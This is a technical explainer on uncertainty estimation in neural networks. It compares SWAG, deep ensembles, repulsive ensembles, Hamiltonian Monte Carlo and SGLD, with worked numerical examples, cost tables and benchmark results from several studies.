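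Suppose a weight has the values 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 after five epochs, and a second weight always moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. If we measure deviations from the final average for simplicity, SWAG's diagonal and low-rank terms give each weight variances of 0.02 and 0.025. SWAG's variance is half their sum, 0.0225, and the covariance between the weights is −0.0125. This gives a correlation of −0.56, although the weights' actual correlation is −1. The diagonal term stabilises the estimate but weakens the correlations.

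For 100 million weights and K = 20, the averages and deviations take 8.8 GB. They can stay in main memory because training uses them only once per epoch. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues trained a pretrained network for ten more epochs and saved the weights four times per epoch. Daxberger and colleagues found that training took almost twice as long as ordinary training. They estimated that 40 snapshots of a small Wide ResNet would take 440 MB.

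### Why SWAG's spread depends on the learning rate

Near a minimum with curvature h, SGD with learning rate η and gradient noise of variance g² settles into a distribution with variance of about

η g² / (2h)

Like the posterior, this distribution is wider where the loss is flatter. But its variance also depends on the learning rate, so doubling η doubles the variance even if the data stay the same. For a fixed minibatch size, g² does not fall as the data set grows, so SWAG's variance, like that of dropout with a fixed rate, may not shrink with more data. The distribution has the same shape as the posterior only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. If g² grows in proportion to h, the variance is the same in steep and flat directions.

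In theory, there is an optimal learning rate at which the distribution should match the posterior. Maddox and colleagues calculated a rate of about 4 for image classifiers, compared with the 0.1 people actually use. The theory also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which the curvature of −272 contradicts. In practice, the learning rate is another setting to tune on validation data.

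Plots of the loss still supported SWAG, because the width of its distribution matched the shape of the loss well in the directions where SWAG had the most variance. The diagonal version had almost no variance in those directions. However, SWAG's stored deviations span at most K of the millions of directions, and Maddox and colleagues expect it to underestimate the variance in most of the others.

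Networks with batch normalisation layers also need a pass through training data for each new weight sample, to recompute the running averages in those layers. Skipping this step clearly worsened the NLL. Maddox and colleagues used 10% of the ImageNet training images for each of 30 samples, which adds up to 3.8 million forward passes. A program can do this once and reuse the results, but it then has to store the statistics for every sample.

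SWAG also explores only the region around one solution. On CIFAR-100, a single SWAG run had an NLL of 0.660, and averaging the predictions of three separate runs reduced it to 0.618.

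## Deep ensembles and Markov chain sampling

Combining separate SWAG runs helps because they can reach different solutions. Deep ensembles rely only on this effect. They keep several complete networks, each with one fixed value per weight, and average their predictions. Markov chain methods also keep complete sets of weights, but collect them along a random path through the posterior.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The method works as follows:

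1. Give K networks different random starting weights.
2. Train each network on the whole data set, in its own random order, with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy.
3. To predict, run all K networks and average their probabilities.

The recommended default is five networks. For regression, each network outputs a mean and a noise variance, which are combined using the law of total variance, as with weight samples. Some practitioners had instead trained networks on squared error and used only the spread of their predictions. This gave worse uncertainty estimates on a test curve with 20 points because the spread leaves out the noise in the data.

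Ensembles commonly train each member on a random resample of the data so that the members differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their results worse. A resample of the same size as the original dataset, drawn with replacement, contains about 63% of the distinct examples, so each network learns from less data.

### What five networks cost

The comparison below is between an ensemble of five and a mean-field network, using the 100-million-weight network from the earlier memory example. Both use 32-bit numbers and the Adam optimiser, and the memory figures exclude activations.

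| | Five ordinary networks | One mean-field network, 20 weight samples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5 ordinary runs | 1 run, with steps roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long |
| Memory during training | 1.6 GB, one network at a time | 4.0 GB |
| Storage for prediction | 2.0 GB | 0.8 GB |
| Forward passes per prediction | 5 | 20 |
| Random weights drawn per prediction | None | 2 billion |

The ensemble takes more training and storage than a mean-field network but less computation per prediction. Any ensemble of more than two networks needs more storage. Five machines can train the networks in parallel without exchanging gradients.

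### Why random starts lead to different solutions

Gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts, and the loss of a neural network has many minima. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested whether different starts lead to different functions. The weight vectors of two separately trained networks were almost orthogonal. That alone proves little, because reordering hidden units also changes the weight vector but not the predictions. They therefore compared predictions too, and measured diversity as

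share of inputs on which two networks predict different classes / error rate of the second network

The division is necessary because less accurate networks disagree more often just by making random mistakes. A second network that has 90% accuracy and disagrees with the first on 8% of images has a diversity of 0.8. One that has 80% accuracy and disagrees on 12% has a diversity of only 0.6.

Fort and colleagues also sampled networks near a single solution, using dropout, two kinds of Gaussian and random directions. These networks combined accuracy and diversity less well than networks trained from new random starts, and the gap widened with harder data and stronger networks. The Gaussians were fitted to weights visited during training, as in SWAG, so the experiment does not test Bayes by Backprop directly, although a mean-field Gaussian also usually surrounds a single solution.

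The order of the training data seems to matter less than the random starting weights. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes earlier work on networks that share the first part of their training and then see the data in different orders. If the shared part lasts past a certain point early in training, the networks end up in the same basin, meaning that the loss stays low along a straight line between them. Networks with different random starting weights reliably reach different basins, although curved paths of low loss can still connect them.

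### Whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. Bayesian averaging assumes that one set of weights is correct and spreads probability over the candidates while the data leave it uncertain which one that is. With enough data, the average concentrates on the best candidate. An ensemble still combines its members however much data there is, which can be an advantage if no single set of weights is correct.

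Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that deep ensembles are a good way to approximate Bayesian averaging. They reasoned that the goal is to estimate the predictive integral, and that a few networks from different modes may do this better than many samples from one mode. The 2021 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference study supports their argument, since the ensemble's predictions were closer to the reference than those from mean-field variational inference.

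D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) argue in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* that nothing guarantees the members of an ordinary ensemble will differ, or that adding members will bring the ensemble's average closer to the average over the posterior. Suppose one mode holds 90% of the posterior probability and another holds 10%, but random starts reach each one half the time. Even an ensemble of a million networks will then weight the two modes about equally.

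An ensemble also doesn't capture the posterior's spread within a mode. In the earlier one-weight regression model, the exact posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5. The loss has a single minimum, so every ensemble member converges to w = 1 and the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero.

D'Angelo and Fortuin's remedy is a repulsive term that pushes the members apart during training:

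wᵢ ← wᵢ + η [ ∇log p(wᵢ|D) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ) ]

Here η is the step size, the gradients are with respect to wᵢ, and k is a kernel that is 1 for identical weights and falls towards zero as they move apart, such as exp(−‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²/h). In the one-weight model with h = 0.5, two members settle at 0.63 and 1.37. Their standard deviation is 0.37, about half the correct 0.71, and no other choice of h does much better with two members. The method is proven to reach the posterior only as the number of members goes to infinity, and the kernel has to narrow as members are added.

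Pushing weights apart may not make an ensemble's predictions more diverse, because two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried pushing apart the networks' outputs on a batch of training inputs. On a one-dimensional curve, this came closer to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than ordinary ensembles or repulsion between weights, which were both too confident between clusters of data. The members can no longer train independently, because each update depends on all of them.

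Another approach adds the missing randomness to the training problem. In the one-weight model, each member trains on its own noisy copy of the observation, drawn from N(2, 1), and its weight is pulled towards its own draw from the prior instead of towards zero. Each trained weight is the average of these two random numbers, so the weights follow the posterior exactly, with mean 1 and variance 0.5. This exact match depends on the model being linear and Gaussian. In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) likewise consider deep ensembles a valid approximation of the posterior only in special cases.

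### Ensembles that share most of their weights

BatchEnsemble reduces storage by having its K members share a weight matrix in each layer. Each member scales the rows and columns of that matrix by its own fixed factors. With four members, a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needs 1,008,000 numbers, compared with four million for four separate layers. A prediction still takes K passes, but a processor can run them as one batch because they all use the same large matrix. Dusenberry and colleagues later made the row and column factors random.

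The members can only rescale the shared weights, so they cannot differ as much as separate networks. In Dusenberry and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100, four fixed sets of factors improved NLL about two-thirds as much as four full-size networks did.

Snapshot ensembles instead reduce training compute by taking all their networks from a single run. The run repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate and saves the weights at the end of each cycle. Snapshot ensembles need as much storage and prediction compute as any other ensemble of the same size, and their networks may lie in the same basin of the loss surface.

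The members of a repulsive last-layer ensemble share every layer except the output layer, and repulsion between their outputs keeps their output layers different. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) applies this method to already trained networks. When Klein compiled several methods for embedded processors, repulsive last-layer ensembles gave the fastest predictions. Like other methods that treat only the last layer as random, they cannot represent uncertainty about the shared features.

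### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, step by step

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over the loss surface

U(w) = −log p(D|w) − log p(w)

Random pushes keep the ball from settling at the minimum. To get from one sample to the next, the program does the following:

1. Draw a momentum v for every weight from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate the ball's path for L steps of size η. Each step changes v by −(η/2)∇U(w), then w by ηv, then v again by −(η/2)∇U(w) at the new position.
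3. Compute the total energy H = U(w) + ½Σv² at both ends of the path.
4. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). Otherwise, stay at the old weights and count them as a sample again.

In the one-weight model, U(w) = (w − 1)² plus a constant, and its gradient is 2w − 2. Starting from w = 0.5 with a momentum of 1 and a step size of 0.5, the path is:

| | w | v | Total energy, without the constant |
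|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| After one step | 1.125 | 1.188 | 0.721 |
| After two steps | 1.688 | 0.781 | 0.778 |

The ball has rolled through the minimum at 1 and partway up the other side. A perfect simulation would keep the energy constant, so the change of 0.028 is numerical error. The program accepts the new weight with 97% probability, and this accept-or-reject step corrects exactly for the simulation's errors.

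The method needs the full data set because U is a sum over all training examples. Minibatch gradients would add noise that changes the energy, and the accept step needs the exact difference in U between the start and end of the path. With 50,000 images, each simulated step therefore takes about as much computation as one epoch of ordinary training, so producing one sample from a path of 1,000 steps takes about as much as 1,000 epochs.

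*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem with large networks. The energy errors add up over the weights, so the step size must shrink as the network grows, or the program will reject nearly every path. With smaller steps, the program moves more slowly through weight space.

### Minibatches with added noise

Welling and Teh introduced stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) in 2011 to make Markov chain sampling practical for large data sets. As Gillis and Trappenberg describe it, the method adds calibrated noise to the updates of SGD:

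w ← w − (η/2) g + √η ζ

Here g is a minibatch estimate of ∇U, with the minibatch's data loss scaled up to the size of the whole data set, and ζ contains a new standard Gaussian draw for each weight at every step. Without the last term, the update is ordinary SGD, which moves toward a minimum of U. The noise is scaled so that, when η is very small, the weights along the path are samples from the posterior. The method has no accept step, so each update takes little more computation than an SGD update.

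The minibatch also contributes noise, which has a variance of (η/2)² V per step if g has variance V. The added noise has variance η. Reducing η by a factor of ten reduces the minibatch's share of the noise by the same factor, so the unwanted noise becomes negligible for small steps. At any practical step size, though, the samples are too spread out. For the one-weight model, where the correct variance is 0.5, the long-run variance has a simple formula, (1 + ηV/4)/(2 − η):

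| Step size η | Variance with exact gradients | Variance with gradient noise V = 100 | Steps to mostly forget the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 1.842 | About 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.628 | About 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.513 | About 1,000 |

A smaller step reduces the bias, but the chain then takes longer to produce a sample that is nearly independent of the last one.

Small steps also tend to keep the chain in the mode where it started. Cyclical SGLD, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, repeatedly raises the step size and lowers it again:

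η = (η₀/2) [1 + cos(πc)]

where c runs from 0 to 1 within each cycle. The step size begins at η₀, which is large enough to carry the weights out of the current mode, and is down to 2.4% of η₀ when 90% of the cycle is over. The program collects samples only in the later part of each cycle. Nothing guarantees that a cycle ends in a new mode, and if four cycles find four modes, each gets a quarter of the samples whatever its posterior probability.

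The peak step size also has to be chosen carefully. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) used cyclical SGLD on a transformer with 22 million weights. It worked with a peak step size of 0.000001, but runs with a peak five times as high diverged.

### What the guarantees cover

Under mild conditions, averages over an HMC chain converge to the exact posterior averages as the chain grows. SGLD has a similar guarantee if its step size shrinks towards zero slowly enough that the step sizes still sum to infinity, for example in proportion to 1/t at step t. Variational methods have no such guarantee, because more computation cannot make a Gaussian fit a posterior of a different shape.

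A finite chain has no guaranteed accuracy. It can stay near one mode for its whole length, producing samples that agree with one another but miss most of the posterior. Running several chains from different starting points can reveal this problem, but chains that agree can still miss important modes.

Sommer and Rügamer conclude that practitioners should worry less about making each step exact. They think poor starting points and too few samples usually cause larger errors than a small finite step size, so the accept step does more harm than good in large networks.

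### Starting chains from a trained ensemble

A chain that starts from random weights may spend most of its time reaching a region that fits the data. Sommer and colleagues' 2025 method instead trains a deep ensemble and starts one chain from each member. The ensemble members reach different modes, and the chains sample the spread of weights around each mode, which an ordinary ensemble does not capture.

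The sampler moves through weight space at constant speed, and the gradient only changes its direction. Each chain takes exactly 60,000 steps with two gradient calculations each. NUTS, the self-tuning form of HMC, needed around 1.1 million gradient calculations for the same job. For networks with two hidden layers of 16 units, the average times in minutes were:

| Data set | Training the ensemble | Sampling with NUTS | Sampling with the new method |
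|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 5.7 | 48.3 | 5.4 |
| Protein structure | 12.4 | 152.9 | 19.5 |

The new sampler and NUTS both started from trained ensembles, and the new sampler had slightly better predictive scores. On a network with 5,426 weights, it finished in under 30 minutes, while NUTS took several hours. Sommer and colleagues also studied larger networks, with up to 106,190 weights, but did not run NUTS on them because it would have taken weeks.

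This method still computes gradients over the full data set. Sommer and colleagues (2026) adapt it to minibatches. Minibatch noise distorts the samples and is much stronger for some weights than for others, so they rescale each weight by the estimated noise in its gradient. This reduced the distortion in most tests on distributions with known answers but did not remove it. They also reject any step with an unusually large energy error. Without this check, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, the same as guessing.

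With these changes, sampling a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights took about 10% longer than training it. For a small language model with 10.8 million weights, sampling took 2.6 times as long as training.

Larger networks are easier to sample in some respects. A chain can get stuck when all the hidden units in a ReLU network are off for an input, because the gradient is then zero. If each of M hidden units is equally likely to be on or off, the chance of this is 2⁻ᴹ, which is 25% with two units and 0.1% with ten. Kobialka and colleagues also found that the distributions of single weights became smoother as networks grew. They ran up to 10,000 chains and collected 10 million samples from small networks, but the predictive score levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains.

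### What still blocks sampling for large models

Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling now takes about as long as training and often predicts better. In one of their regression tests, an ensemble needed 35 networks to match a single chain, and training them took longer than running the chain. But the chain produced 1,000 sets of weights, so each of its predictions took almost 30 times as many forward passes as the ensemble's.

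The ResNet-18 test has the same imbalance. Eight chains with 100 samples each raised accuracy from 90.0% for the eight starting networks to 91.4%, but that meant storing and running 800 networks instead of eight. In 32-bit numbers, the 800 networks take up 36 GB, compared with 0.36 GB for the eight.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) made the comparison with equal computation per prediction. It studied networks trained on many artificial data sets to make predictions for a new table of data. An ordinary deep ensemble achieved most of the attainable gain and required no sampler settings. Sampling is therefore most attractive when training time is the main limit and slow predictions are acceptable.

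For a language model with 7 billion weights, 100 samples in 16-bit numbers would take up 1.4 terabytes. Sommer and Rügamer name compressing many samples and finding enough different modes as the two main open problems. Starting chains from an ensemble requires several complete training runs, which few organisations could afford for their largest models.

One way to avoid both problems is to sample only some of a model's weights. Sommer and Rügamer cite an experiment on Llama 3 that sampled 218 million of its 8 billion weights during fine-tuning. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text rose from 0.80 to 0.95, but the loss on English text also rose, from 4.20 to 4.40.

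## How the methods compare when measured side by side

Shen and colleagues tested most of these methods on one small image classifier, a ResNet-20 with 272,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10. Each training run lasted 200 epochs with minibatches of 50, and the results below are averages over five repetitions. Sampling methods averaged each prediction over 64 weight samples, except dropout, which used 32 because more brought no improvement. The Laplace approximation covered only the last layer.

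| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.86% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.09% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Laplace | 91.52% | 0.284 | 0.033 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.85% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| SWAG | 92.45% | 0.230 | 0.024 |
| VOGN | 92.37% | 0.226 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.71% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Ensemble of five SGD networks | 93.57% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Five IVON runs combined | 94.37% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

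On these images, Bayes by Backprop was less accurate and worse calibrated than SGD, with the same NLL, although each prediction took 64 forward passes instead of one. Dropout was as accurate as SGD and much better calibrated.

The ensemble had the best accuracy and NLL of the standard methods, but three single-run methods were better calibrated. Combining five IVON runs improved accuracy and NLL further but more than tripled the calibration error. Averaging well-calibrated networks tends to produce underconfident predictions, because accuracy usually rises while the averaged prediction is never more confident than its members are on average. A single IVON run was right on 92.7% of the images, with average confidence within 0.8 points of that. Five such runs together can therefore be at most about 93.5% confident on average, but they were right on 94.4% of the images.

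Shen and colleagues, who developed IVON, tuned its settings on this same network and data set. They fixed the dropout rate at 5% and started Bayes by Backprop with the same spread as IVON. Better settings for dropout and Bayes by Backprop might narrow the gaps.

### Unfamiliar and corrupted images

The order changes when the task is to recognise unfamiliar images. Shen and colleagues showed the trained classifiers photographs of house numbers and flowers, neither of which is a CIFAR-10 class:

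| Method | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.867 | 0.863 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| Laplace | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.880 | 0.878 |
| SWAG | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| VOGN | 0.893 | 0.890 |
| IVON | 0.892 | 0.890 |

SWAG, VOGN and IVON are too close to rank, since their scores varied by about 0.005 to 0.01 between runs. Bayes by Backprop did better than SGD on the flowers. The two methods had nearly equal AUROC values on the house numbers, but with a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images, Bayes by Backprop accepted 24.5% of the house numbers and SGD accepted 20.7%.

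Data can also shift more gradually, for example when images become blurred or noisy. Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison under such shifts in 2019. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deep ensembles in that comparison consistently did better than other methods as the shift grew.

Newer tests show some exceptions. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Shen and colleagues found that IVON was the best single-run method when corruption was mild, but SWAG was clearly better when it was severe. Good results on clean images therefore did not guarantee good results on badly corrupted ones. Ensembles have also done poorly on unfamiliar inputs in some small-network tests.

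### Small networks and small data sets

Gibson and colleagues fitted a network with ten hidden units to noisy points from a sine curve. Each method had to produce a band that contains the true curve 90% of the time. The table gives the share of the curve that the bands covered, both where there were training data and further out:

| Method | Near the data | Away from the data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
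| Deep ensemble | 18% | 37% | 2.1 s |
| Networks trained on resampled data | 74% | 61% | 4.1 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88% | 0% | 0.43 s |
| Laplace | 75% | 75% | 0.012 s |
| Ribbon | 90% | 86% | 0.033 s |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (NUTS) | 82% | 96% | 19.1 s |

The ensemble did badly because its members learned nearly the same curve. Gibson and colleagues caution that the poor result may not apply to ensembles in general, because the network was so small. The ensemble's coverage was close to the target on California house prices, where the networks had 64 hidden units and the intervals included noise. The Laplace bands were too narrow on the sine curve and too wide on the house prices.

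The times leave out training the first network. They include training the ensemble's extra networks but not the dropout network, so they measure the delay after a first model exists rather than the total time. Gibson and colleagues, who developed Ribbon, calibrated a setting that scales the width of its bands. Scaling the ensemble's bands in the same way would have raised its coverage too.

Zhan and colleagues asked how much such rankings depend on which training examples a researcher happens to have. They compared six methods, including Bayes by Backprop, on five regression data sets, and drew 50 random training sets of each size. Their main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole predicted distribution with the observed value. For a prediction without any spread it equals the absolute error, and lower is better. On artificial data, the average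 scores of four methods were:

| Method | 30 examples | 50 examples | 200 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with predicted noise | 0.310 | 0.277 | 0.247 | 0.216 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.161 | 0.149 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.223 | 0.206 | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| SWAG | 1.399 | 1.287 | 0.190 | 0.175 |

The ensemble was better than dropout with 30 examples and worse with 50 or more. On a data set on building energy efficiency, dropout was better with 50 examples and the ensemble was better with 200. On one on concrete strength, even 500 examples were too few to separate the two methods. SWAG often failed to converge on the smallest sets, and its averages there exclude the failed runs.

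A real difference between two methods can also be too small for a single experiment to detect reliably. With 50 examples, dropout's average lead over the ensemble was 0.014, and their scores had standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.017 across training sets. If the two scores vary independently, dropout would come out ahead in only about 73% of experiments that use one training set. Most published comparisons repeat training with several random seeds but keep the same training data, so they don't measure this variation.

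### A genomics study that favours the Bayesian network

In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) compared how a mean-field Bayesian network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of ten networks predict a cell's type and which proteins bind to a piece of DNA or RNA. They trained all three to similar accuracy and measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predicted probability.

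In one test, the training examples of a rare cell type were cut from 2,673 to 587. When the mean-field network predicted that type, its uncertainty was about 49 times as high as before. The ensemble's was about 2.3 times as high, and dropout's did not change. This is the clearest result in favour of learned weight uncertainty, because the network had less evidence about those cells.

A second test on imbalanced data is harder to interpret. Saran and colleagues added many examples of two proteins and left a third, QKI, with about 820. The mean-field network and dropout then became more uncertain when predicting QKI, while the ensemble became more confident about all three proteins. Saran and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the ensemble, but greater confidence is not necessarily wrong, because extra data reduce epistemic uncertainty on average under an exact posterior.

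Networks trained on human RNA were also applied to coronavirus genomes. For telling viral from human sequences, AUROC was 0.89 for dropout, 0.87 for the mean-field network and 0.84 for the ensemble. No method consistently had the best NLL. The mean-field network had the lowest NLL on the cell data and the highest when one sequence could bind several proteins.

The mean-field network needed much more training, up to 1,000 epochs compared with at most 50 for dropout and, on most tasks, 50 for each of the ten ensemble members. Predictions took 100 passes with the mean-field network or dropout and ten with the ensemble. The mean-field network also trained less reliably. On the imbalanced version of the task with several proteins per sequence, two of its five runs reached accuracies of 67% and 79%, while the others reached 84% to 92%. Accuracy with dropout and ensembles varied by less than three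 percentage points.

### The 2021 competition

A method can predict well without coming close to the posterior. The competition that an early version of IVON won at the 2021 NeurIPS conference therefore compared each entry's predictions with a reference from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Shen and colleagues report these scores:

| Entry | Same class as the reference, CIFAR-10 | Same class, medical images | Distance from the reference, regression |
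|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Several runs of an early IVON | 78.7% | 88.4% | 0.094 |
| 2. Several runs of SWAG, with SGLD | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.166 |
| 3. Sequential anchored ensemble | 77.3% | 87.5% | 0.116 |

All three entries combined several solutions, which fits the evidence that one Gaussian around one solution leaves out much of the posterior. The winning margin on CIFAR-10 was only 0.9 points, and the SWAG entry was ahead on the medical images. Even the winner's predicted class differed from the reference's on more than a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images.

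The current version of IVON scores 78.2%, 89.1% and 0.075 on the same tasks. Methods score better the more closely they match the reference, including any mistakes in the reference.

### What each method requires

The figures in the next table are relative to one ordinary network, which is 1 in every column. They are based on 20 weight samples per prediction for the sampling methods, 20 stored deviations for SWAG and one weight sample per training step for the variational methods. The Markov chain row is based on eight chains that start from trained networks and keep 100 samples each. The training figures exclude tuning and are rough because they come from different networks and machines.

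| Method | Stored numbers | Training computation or time | Passes per prediction | Typical strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fast and simple |
| Bayes by Backprop | 2 | 1.5 to 2, more if it converges slowly | 20 | Responds to rare classes; many weights can go |
| IVON | 2 | 1 to 1.25 | 20 | Accuracy and calibration from one run |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | 20 | Needs no change to training |
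| Laplace, last layer | Slightly over 1 | Slightly over 1 | 1 | Works on an already trained network |
| SWAG | 22 | 1 to 2 | 20 | Severely corrupted images |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 | Accuracy and NLL |
| Markov chains | 800 | About 17 | 800 | Covers several modes and the spread within each |

Which method takes the least computation overall depends on how many predictions it will make. In the ResNet-20 test, IVON trained as fast as SGD, so the five-network ensemble needed four more training runs than IVON. Training on one image takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, so one run of 200 epochs on 50,000 images takes as much as about 30 million passes, and four runs take as much as about 120 million. IVON with 64 samples needs 59 more passes per prediction than the ensemble, so after about two million predictions the ensemble has used less computation in total.

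### What an equal-budget test would hold fixed

Most of these comparisons give some methods more computation than others. In the ResNet-20 test, the ensemble had five training runs and five passes per prediction, IVON had one run and 64 passes, and SGD had one of each. Shen and colleagues' results also allow a fairer comparison, with one run and one pass for both IVON and SGD:

| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
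|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.86% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 92.53% | 0.256 | 0.034 |
| IVON, 64 samples | 92.71% | 0.219 | 0.008 |

Without sampling, IVON keeps most of its gain in accuracy and nearly half of its gain in NLL, but most of its improvement in calibration requires sampling.

Methods trained for the same number of epochs can also differ in how many updates they make. In Abdennadher and Garner's speech tests, IVON used smaller minibatches than Adam, so in 30 epochs on spoken digits it made about 15,600 updates and Adam only about 2,000. This may explain part of IVON's higher accuracy (99.5% compared with 98.1%).

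A fair test would give every method the same:

- training computation, including all the runs spent on choosing settings
- number of passes per prediction, and a limit on stored numbers
- architecture, data augmentation and validation data
- chance to rescale its confidence or the width of its intervals on validation data
- collection of randomly drawn training sets, with several random seeds for each

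Under such rules, an ensemble would have to use smaller networks or train each one for less time. It can keep its advantage with smaller networks. Dusenberry and colleagues found that four narrower networks together predicted much better than one ordinary network of the same total size.
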